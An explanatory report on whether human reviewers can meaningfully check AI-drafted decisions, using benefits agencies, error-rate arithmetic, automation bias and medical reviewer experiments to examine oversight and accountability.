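# Can human reviewers meaningfully check AI output, and who is accountable when they cannot?

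## What a human checkpoint is and what it is for

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations routinely promise it when they use AI, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system in a specific task, and judges it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The most familiar form of oversight is the human checkpoint, where a person must approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Much of the literature calls this person the "human in the loop". Any checkpoint raises the questions of whether the person can catch the system's mistakes and who should answer for those that get through.

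### The benefits officer

In a benefits agency, for example, an AI system might read the file on a claim and draft a decision with reasons. An officer, the reviewer, can sign the draft, rewrite it or reject it, and nothing reaches the claimant until she acts. Her supervisor sets how many cases she must close each week. The agency, which chose the system and assigned her to check it, is the deployer, and the company that built the system is the provider. The claimant sees none of this and loses the money if the officer signs a wrongful refusal.

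Nevada's employment department is introducing a similar checkpoint for appeals over unemployment benefits. Under the plan described in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a Google-run tool reviews the hearing material, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling, which a state employee called a referee must sign. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* reports that if the referee disagrees and does not sign, staff revise the document and the agency investigates what happened. "We have to have human review with everything that we do," the department's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports the same promise from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where an official assured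 a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim.

Nevada officials expect the AI to draft a ruling in five minutes and a person to review it in 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. For the simplest appeals, a proper review could therefore take as long as the entire process does without AI, so any time saved has to come from complex cases or shorter reviews.

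A human decision checks an AI system only if it reviews the system's output. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select benefit claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that staff will always decide the selected cases. The model's output is the selection, which already subjects the claimant to a review that may be intrusive and stressful. (Only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the scheme.) Staff who decide these cases are checking the claims, so the model goes unchecked unless someone also approves its selections.

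### Two jobs for one signature

The officer's signature is meant to stop wrong decisions from going out and to ensure that a person answers for each decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the human who prevents unintended harm to aviation, and the human who authorises consequential actions to the debate over autonomous weapons. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, make a similar distinction between practical reasons for oversight (a fallback when the system fails) and ethical ones (accountability, and human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives). The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, set out a wider range of roles that a human might fill, so that regulators can choose among them knowingly.

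The distinction matters because a checkpoint can supply an answerable person while catching almost no mistakes. Suppose the officer signs every draft unread. Each claimant gets a letter with a human name on it, and the agency can say who decided, but every mistake the system made goes out uncorrected. In Nevada, the signature could also make the mistake harder to correct in court. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a commentary published by a Fordham law journal, points out that a district court there "cannot substitute its own judgment" for the referee's, so the court would be deferring to a judgment that the referee might never have made.

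Nominal review is review that exists on paper but has little or no effect on outcomes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes, and that it should not serve to deflect accountability for what the system decides. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats a harsher charge, that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then "shirk accountability" for the harm. Naming an officer may still do some good, because someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to read the file. That does not help if she lacks the time or the documents, and Gaube and colleagues describe people in this position as having "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm.

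### What success would look like

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels at which oversight can succeed, each more demanding than the one before.

- **Handover.** The human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The officer would decide a claim herself because, say, the income records conflict with what the claimant declared. This works only if something alerts her, and the EDPS cautions that systems often cannot tell when they are out of their depth.
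- **Error detection.** The system produces a draft as usual, the draft is wrong, and the officer notices and overrides it. Her success depends on whether the error is visible at all, on her ability to recognise it and on what she can do about it.
- **Synergy.** The officer overrides the wrong drafts and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either the system or the officer would alone.

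Synergy is hard because a reviewer can accept a wrong output or overturn a correct one. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that she catches, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that she changes or rejects. Both differ from the override rate, which is the share of all outputs that she changes or rejects. Of the three, the override rate is the easiest for an agency to calculate from its own records.

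A worked example shows how much these can differ. At the 90 per cent success rate that Nevada's contract requires, 100 of 1,000 drafts would be wrong. The reviewers below are invented, and the calculations assume that they properly correct every error they catch and that overturning a correct draft produces a wrong decision.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts caught (of 100) | Right drafts overturned (of 900) | Override rate | Wrong decisions sent out |
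|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Changes one draft in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| Reads with care | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 85 |
| Never errs | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

The random reviewer and the perfect one have the same override rate. In general, if *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, the share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. The checkpoint reduces errors only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With one draft in ten wrong, the detection rate must be more than nine times the false override rate. With one in a hundred wrong, it must be more than 99 times as high, so an officer who overturns just 1 per cent of the good drafts would have to catch practically every bad one to break even. The better the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it.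 (Counting errors this way treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equal, which a claimant would dispute.)

The careful reader in the table passes the test of error detection, since 85 wrong decisions are fewer than 100. The table doesn't show whether she achieves synergy, because it leaves out how well she would have done with the file and no draft. If she would have got 930 of the 1,000 right by herself, the checkpoint's 915 is better than the machine's 900 but worse than the officer working alone. Crootof and colleagues have this sort of outcome in mind when they warn regulators against simply combining what humans do well with what machines do well. Putting a person into an automated process creates a new, hybrid system with problems of its own.

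The Nevada Independent explains that the 90 per cent figure means state workers judged the ruling correct nine times out of ten. An error that the workers cannot detect would therefore count as a success.

### Automation bias, and two kinds of knowledge

The best-known explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. The officer might sign a refusal that the file contradicts because the draft reads well, or overlook a doctor's letter because the draft never mentions it. The EDPS attributes this tendency partly to trust in the system's apparent expertise, which is strongest where people feel unqualified to disagree, and partly to the way an output frames the choices before anyone starts to think. Nevada state senator Skip Daly described the effect of habit: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable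 with it."

The term "automation bias" is easy to overuse. Agreeing with a system that is usually right is sensible, and an officer who signs nine drafts in ten may be doing her job properly. She shows the bias when she relies on the draft instead of the evidence. Missed errors can also have other causes. An officer who has four minutes per file, or no access to the hearing transcript, will miss things however sceptical she is, and warning her about automation bias would not solve either problem.

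The officer also needs two kinds of knowledge. Subject expertise is the knowledge needed to judge whether an output is right without the AI's help, which here means knowing benefits law and how to read evidence. System knowledge is knowledge of how and where this system tends to fail. In testing in Nevada, the tool at times cited the wrong state law and at times failed to gather information from all the appeal documents (Sewell says that both faults are fixed). An officer with subject expertise would recognise that the cited section does not apply, and one with system knowledge would know to compare the draft against the list of documents before reading its reasoning.

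Faas and colleagues observed how a lack of system knowledge hampers reviewers. They asked people with expertise in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about fifteen seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used the AI's strengths and weaknesses to decide what to check. These design workshops were small and recorded what participants thought of their methods, so they can't establish which method catches more errors. The case for a reviewer's other needs, such as time and the authority to say no, is theoretical.

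### Single checks, audits and blame

At a checkpoint, a reviewer examines each output before it takes effect, whereas an audit covers many outputs afterwards. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while reviewing aggregate performance copes with volume but comes late for the person who has been harmed. An officer reviewing one file at a time is also unlikely to notice that the system refuses one group of claimants more often than another. In April the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported, according to FedScoop, that 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters had left out findings in the claimant's favour and had incomplete summaries of the evidence. These faults are much easier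 to see across thousands of files than in one. Auditors can also measure how well the checkpoint works by re-deciding a sample of signed cases from scratch and counting what the reviewers missed.

When an error gets through, the question of who was responsible can mean several things. Moral responsibility depends on what a person did, what she knew and whether she could have acted otherwise. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to somebody who can impose consequences, such as a supervisor or a court. Legal liability exists where the law attaches a penalty or a duty to compensate, and it can fall on an organisation whose staff did nothing blameworthy. An officer who signs unread drafts because her quota leaves no time to read them is accountable, since her name is on the letter. The agency may be liable, but the officer's moral responsibility is much less clear.

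On one influential view, the answer to that last question depends on whether the check could work at all. Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has intentions that fit the role. They summarise this joint work in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. It follows that a well-meaning officer whose working conditions make effective review impossible is not morally responsible for the errors she misses. One could object that she might have refused to sign, or reported the quota. But the argument shifts attention to whoever set the conditions, and legal writers have begun to do the same. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail in ways outside the human's control and warns against "scapegoating", and *Humans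 Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

Evidence on human checkpoints comes from several kinds of sources. In experiments, researchers can plant known errors and measure how often reviewers catch them and how often they wrongly override correct output, though usually in artificial conditions. Records from deployed systems cover real work but seldom show which overrides were right. Surveys record what reviewers say they do. Case reports trace how a particular error got past a person, but not how often that happens. Statutes and court rulings establish what a check must include to count in law, but not whether it catches errors.

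## Theory: what a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

A person can have full authority to reject a draft and still have no real chance of catching its mistakes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk and give four conditions for doing that reliably. The person needs causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see that something is wrong and what would fix it), self-control (the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly).

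### How each condition can fail

The benefits officer could lack any one of these while having the other three. Suppose she spots a wrongful refusal and rejects it, but the payment system has already acted on the draft and nobody reads her rejection. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work, and distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive. If each rejection takes the officer an hour of paperwork, she still has causal power but also a reason not to use it.

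An officer whose rejections take effect may still lack epistemic access, because the file omits the hearing transcript or she doesn't know the rule that the draft misapplies. She needs to know enough to recognise and correct the model's mistakes, but not how the model works.

Self-control fails when an officer at the end of a long shift reads a draft without taking it in. Sterz and colleagues also count it as a failure of self-control when a job is too dull for a normal person to concentrate on, so the fault may lie in the work. Even an officer who is alert, informed and able to act may want something other than to catch errors, such as to meet her weekly target. Making her account for her decisions can backfire. If she must file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may let a bad draft stand to avoid the paperwork.

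The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, arguing that different tasks demand different things. This vagueness makes it easy to claim that the conditions are met, since an agency can describe almost any officer as sufficiently informed. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing a checkpoint that fails than for certifying one that works, which requires measuring the share of errors its reviewers catch.

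### From a clue in the file to a correction

Gaube and colleagues break the knowledge condition into steps. A reviewer works from cues, pieces of information that point to a problem. A cue must be available to her, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly.

Suppose a draft refuses benefits because the claimant left her job voluntarily, but a doctor's letter shows that she resigned on medical advice. If the letter is in another department's system, the reviewing officer cannot find the error however carefully she reads. If the letter is page 61 of an 80-page file and the draft never mentions it, the officer may miss it even when it is on her screen. Or she may read it but mistake it for a routine sick note, because she doesn't know that the rules treat medical advice as a good reason to resign. Telling her to be more careful could help only in the second situation. The agency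 would need to fix its records in the first, give her more time or a better display in the second, and train her in the third.

The officer misses an error if the cue is lost at any step, so small losses compound. If each of the three steps succeeds nine times in ten, she recognises only 73 per cent of the errors. She then needs causal power, the ability to act on what she has found.

Gaube and colleagues treat reviewing as signal detection, a theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. The reviewer gathers evidence until she has enough to justify stepping in. Her results depend on how well the evidence separates wrong drafts from right ones and how much of it she requires. A more sceptical reviewer needs less evidence before she steps in, so she catches more wrong drafts but also overturns more right ones. To catch more wrong drafts while overturning fewer right ones, she needs better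 evidence, more knowledge or more time.

### When review lowers the number of errors

Suppose the agency's system drafts 10,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Without review, 500 wrong decisions go out. A careful officer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong drafts and overturns 2 per cent of the right ones misses 100 errors and creates 190, so 290 wrong decisions go out. A hurried officer who catches 20 per cent and overturns 5 per cent misses 400 and creates 475, so 875 wrong decisions go out. That is more than with no review, even though she can point to 100 errors she corrected.

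Dividing both sides of the break-even condition, *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, by *ef* turns it into a comparison of two ratios:

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

The right-hand side is the number of correct drafts for every incorrect one, which is 19 at a 5 per cent error rate. The careful officer's ratio of *d* to *f* is 40, well above 19, but the hurried officer's is 4, which is below it.

Suppose the provider improves the system until only 1 per cent of its drafts are wrong. The ratio a reviewer must exceed then rises from 19 to 99. If the careful officer works as before, she catches 80 of the 100 errors in 10,000 drafts but spoils 198 good drafts. As a result, 218 wrong decisions go out, compared with 100 without her review. At her ratio of 40, review stops helping once the error rate falls below about 2.4 per cent.

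She could adapt by demanding stronger evidence before she overturns a draft. The simplest signal detection model assumes that evidence from right and wrong drafts follows two bell curves of equal width. In that model, she could cut her false overrides from 198 to about 12 without getting any better at telling the drafts apart. But she would then catch only 44 of the 100 errors, and about 68 wrong decisions would go out. So review can still help with a very accurate system, but an officer whose ability stays the same has to let more of the errors through. She also has to know roughly how accurate the system is.

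The errors that remain in a better system may also be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested untrained people on pairs of faces that commercial recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. The reviewers caught a significant number of these false matches under a range of settings. At the strictest setting, where an algorithm wrongly matches about one pair of different people in 100,000, their detection rate fell by more than half. A plausible explanation is that the pairs still wrongly matched at that setting are the ones that look most alike.

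These calculations assume that an officer who catches an error also corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits, treats correction as a separate step that can fail and takes up the reviewer's time even when it does. At the 5 per cent error rate, if the careful officer properly corrected only 80 per cent of the errors she caught, 370 wrong decisions would go out instead of 290.

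### Unequal harms and the cost of review

The calculations also count every error as equally bad. Let *m* be the harm from a wrong draft that goes out, *s* the harm from a right draft that the officer spoils, and *c* the cost of reviewing one draft. Review is then worthwhile if

*edm* > (1 − *e*)*fs* + *c*.

At the 1 per cent error rate, the careful officer corrects 80 drafts and spoils 198. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she does more good than harm if a missed error is at least two and a half times as bad as a spoiled draft. Suppose each missed error is a wrongful refusal that costs $5,000 in hardship and appeals, and each spoiled draft costs $1,000. Her work on the 10,000 drafts is then worth $202,000, or about $20 a draft, and the agency should pay for it only if her time costs less than that. An agency that cares mostly about one kind of mistake may therefore be right to keep a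 reviewer who raises the total number of errors, but it has to say which mistakes it will accept more of to reduce the others.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies a similar rule to single fields in a document. Reviewing a field has a lower expected loss than accepting the AI's reading only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the probability that the AI read the field correctly, *r* is the probability that the field is still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. Because these values differ between fields, no single confidence cut-off works for all of them. A slightly doubtful bank account number may be worth reviewing even if a very doubtful middle initial is not, because an error in the account number is likely to cause a larger loss.

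### Sending doubtful cases to a second look

The agency can also change which drafts the officer sees. Suppose the improved system marks 1,000 of its 10,000 drafts as doubtful, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. The error rate among them is 6 per cent, high enough for the careful officer to help. If she reads only these, a tenth of the drafts, she catches 48 errors and spoils about 19 good drafts. The total number of wrong drafts falls to 71.

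Alternatively, the officer could read every draft and pass those she wants to reject to a colleague, with a rejection standing only if both agree. If the colleague is as accurate as she is and judges independently, together they catch 64 errors and wrongly reject only 4 correct drafts, but the colleague has to read 278 files.

| Arrangement (10,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong) | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions sent out |
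|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful officer reads everything | 80 | 198 | 218 |
| She demands stronger evidence before overturning | 44 | 12 | 68 |
| She reads only the 1,000 doubtful drafts | 48 | 19 | 71 |
| A colleague must confirm each of her rejections | 64 | 4 | 40 |

Both arrangements depend on conditions that the agency would have to measure. If the colleague endorses every rejection, the total returns to 218. Selection works only if the drafts the system marks as uncertain are more likely than others to contain errors. If the 1,000 marked drafts contained 10 errors, the same as a random sample, the officer would catch 8, spoil about 20 correct drafts and leave the agency worse off than with no review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption when it derives the best use of a fixed review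 budget for yes-or-no decisions. If the system's probabilities are accurate and both kinds of error matter equally, people should review the cases with probabilities closest to 50 per cent.

Even good selection misses confident mistakes, and in the example 40 errors go out unreviewed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* addresses this by combining AI flags with ordinary review of unflagged cases, because some types of error never trigger a flag, however sensitive the detector is.

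### When checking is easier than doing

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on what comes with the draft. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Checkable evidence is material, such as a source, a test or a formal proof, that lets a reviewer verify an output with less work than redoing it.

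Faster lookups make full checking worthwhile at lower error rates. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment in which an AI model reviewed AI drafts, the instructions counted each line looked up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so full checking was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts had an error. If a link to the right passage cut each lookup to one minute, that threshold would fall to 1.5 per cent.

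The parts of a benefits draft differ in what a reviewer needs to check them. When the draft cites a section of the law and a page of the file, the officer can open both, though she must still judge whether they support the conclusion. If the system finds a missing payslip in a 400-page file, anyone can recognise it without expertise, although seeing one payslip doesn't show that there isn't another. But whether a claimant had good cause to resign may depend on weighing conflicting testimony against past rulings, and a fluent wrong answer can look just like a right one to a reviewer without the knowledge to do this. If she cannot tell the difference, she rejects right and wrong drafts at the same rate, so *d* equals *f*, and her review reduces errors only if more than half of the drafts are wrong.

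In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics covering 372 groups of results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company supplied formal versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument. A reader who could never have found such a proof, or even followed it, can run the checker to learn whether each step is valid. The manuscripts without a formal proof need an expert reader, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes OpenAI's caution that some of these could contain problems.

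OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. The company also revised 14 others. A company representative said about half the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

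Expert reading can also overturn a confident judgment. In February, OpenAI released its attempts at ten research problems and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one proof the company had been confident in turned out to be wrong after specialists examined it.

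A formal proof still leaves some things unchecked, most importantly whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from the company Axiom that takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and writes a proof, which a separate program then verifies. That program checks only the proof of the translated problem. If the translation adds a condition that nothing can satisfy, the theorem becomes trivially true and the program accepts it, but the original question remains open. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, which is usually far less work than checking the whole proof. Experts also have to judge whether the result is new, whether its assumptions are reasonable and whether it matters.

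A benefits agency could use a similar checker to confirm that a refusal follows from the rules and the recorded facts. If the system had recorded a resignation on medical advice as "left voluntarily", the checker would still pass the refusal.

### Lost practice and wandering attention

A checkpoint that works in its first month may not work in its third year. The classic explanation is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators in industrial plants who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may lose hers after years of monitoring. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and new staff have difficulty acquiring it, because people learn it by controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators,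 which later generations would not have. Operators also take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average despite having had little practice.

Attention is another problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a source on which little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

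She calls monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has installed a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the work. The company cannot then expect a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are right.

Only some of this applies to a benefits office. The half-hour limit concerns watching a dial on which little happens, so it may not apply to an officer who receives a draft every few minutes and must act on each one, although she could come to sign drafts as mechanically as the operator fills in the log. She can also take a file away and think about it, whereas a plant operator may have to react in seconds. The argument about lost practice applies more directly. Officers who learned the law by writing decisions can draw on that experience, which officers hired to sign drafts may never get. How fast such skills fade, and whether reviewing drafts preserves some of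 them, are empirical questions that Bainbridge's reasoning cannot settle.

Her remedies are regular spells of manual control and practice on simulators. For the agency, that would mean having officers decide some claims without a draft. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes a similar argument about the EU's AI Act, observing that a law guaranteeing that a person can intervene does not ensure that they still know when they should.

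### Why better systems may get less effort

Even an officer who keeps her skills may use them less as the system improves. Reading a file properly takes time and effort, and the reward is the chance of catching an error she would otherwise have missed. When the share of wrong drafts falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, that chance falls by four-fifths. She would then have reason to read as closely as before only if catching an error were worth five times as much to her.

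Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an analysis in which Bastani and Cachon also conclude that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists ways an organisation might respond. The organisation could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

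Choosing a less accurate system to keep reviewers alert looks like a mistake on the numbers used here. With the system that gets 5 per cent wrong, the careful officer misses 100 errors and adds 190 of her own, for a total of 290. With the system that gets 1 per cent wrong, 100 errors go out if nobody reads the drafts. Less effort from the reviewer need not mean worse decisions overall, but it becomes a serious problem if the remaining errors are unusually harmful, or if the agency still tells claimants that a person has properly considered their case.

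*Counting the Bandages* offers a limited test of whether reviewers behave this way. When the AI reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but in almost every review it checked either nothing or everything, switching near the error rate at which checking everything became worthwhile. The test shows only how one AI model responded to costs stated in its instructions. A benefits officer usually isn't told the error rate, and she may read carefully because she cares about the claimant or skim because she has a quota, however accurate the system is.

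### When volume outruns capacity

Effort doesn't help if there are too many drafts to read. Naito expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review one output properly, and *C* is the reviewers' total available time. If 10,000 drafts need 15 minutes each, the agency needs 2,500 hours of reviewers' time. Once the work exceeds the time available, reviewers must skip some outputs or read them all less thoroughly, and the detection rate falls.

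Suppose the system still gets 5 per cent of drafts wrong and the number of drafts doubles to 20,000 with no new staff. If the careful officers read half of them as carefully as before and sign the rest unread, their overall detection rate drops from 80 to 40 per cent, and the number of errors they miss rises from 100 to 600. The number they catch stays at 400, so an agency that tracks only corrections would not notice that more errors were getting through.

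Naito argues that hiring can only postpone the problem if the review load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff delays the problem by 2.6 years. Once the load exceeds capacity, review becomes nominal because reviewers keep approving outputs too fast to read them properly. He proposes limiting the flow of work into review.

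Naito acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the conclusion depends on its premises. He assumes that responsibility for errors stays with the reviewers or the organisation using the AI, which is a matter of law and policy. He also assumes that review capacity grows slowly and that anyone can easily submit more material, which are empirical claims. He calls the capacity limit itself an "uncalibrated hypothesis". He does cite some evidence that review time affects quality, from research on patent examiners. Promotions that reduced their hours for each application led to less searching, more grants and patents of lower average validity.

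Naito excludes from his argument work that a machine can formally verify and settings such as diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls the caseload and better supervision may keep pace. A benefits agency falls between these and his main examples of patent offices, courts and journals. It cannot choose how many people lose their jobs, and claimants may use AI to write more or longer appeals, but it decides how many drafts each officer must sign. Naito's earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), assumes that economic pressure pushes AI output beyond what people can process, which fits this case better. If an agency responded to faster drafting by raising its quotas, it would create the overload itself.

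## Experiments with reviewers who are experts in the subject

Human review should be most likely to work when the reviewer is an expert in the subject. Researchers have tested this mostly with doctors. They show doctors cases along with an AI's advice, some of which is wrong, and record how often the doctors reach the right answer. The doctors usually make their own diagnoses with the advice in view, whereas the benefits officer approves or rejects a draft, but both have to decide when to override the AI.

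### A heart-sound AI that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with an AI recommendation, and the researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation tests. The researchers had actually set the recommendations by hand, so that the AI was right 90, 60, 50 and then 0 per cent of the time in successive blocks of ten recordings. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was malfunctioning.

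Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45 per cent in the first block to 58.33 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so they caught 58.33 per cent of the errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

The opening block shows the opposite problem. Participants were wrong 18.55 per cent of the time, but would have been wrong only 10 per cent of the time if they had copied the AI. They must have rejected between about 10 and 21 per cent of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the single wrong one. Once the AI got worse, they outperformed it, so they were overriding some of its errors, but they did worse than they would have done alone.

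That comparison comes from half of the participants, 24 people, who classified each sound before they saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks. Schlicker and her co-authors had expected this group to catch more errors, because committing to an answer forces a person to think about the evidence. But in the last block, 52.08 per cent of the group's final answers were correct, compared with 64.58 per cent for participants who saw the recommendation from the start. Results varied widely within both small groups, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does show that people can reach an answer by themselves and still abandon it after seeing a recommendation.

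They may have had a sensible reason to. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, she should think the odds are six to one that she is wrong. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Their confidence in their initial answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were no worse. Their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. In the terms used earlier, the physicians had some subject expertise but false system knowledge.

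Few of them updated that knowledge. After the experiment, six people (12.5 per cent) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 per cent said so.

Many of the participants were not yet experts. Final-year students made up 37.5 per cent of the sample and only 23 per cent were experienced physicians, though neither experience nor self-rated skill changed the results. Participants also judged the heart sounds without examining a patient or consulting a history. Every participant saw the AI decline in the same order, so the design cannot separate the effect of a failing AI from order effects such as tiredness. It also cannot show whether the wrong advice or the mismatched pictures did more damage in the last block. Unaided accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that the pictures alone didn't make the sounds much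 harder to classify.

### What earlier experiments had found

In the best-known earlier study, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

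| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience barely affected accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced reviewers did much better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. Part of each group's gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may reflect help from the right ones as well as harm from the wrong ones. The heart-sound experiment confirms that wrong advice pulls doctors away from right answers. It did not show that experience protects them, but it included only 11 experienced physicians, too few to test this well.

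*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23).

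The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. At classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The proposed explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing participants an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

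This pattern suggests that when an organisation adopts an AI because it outperforms the staff, having staff review its output tends to lower accuracy. But this assumes that the AI keeps working properly. In the heart-sound experiment, participants made the results worse than the AI's when it was 90 per cent accurate and better when it was 60 per cent accurate or less. A checkpoint that somewhat lowers accuracy in normal operation could therefore still be worth having in case the AI breaks down, if reviewers limit the damage and breakdowns are common or harmful enough.

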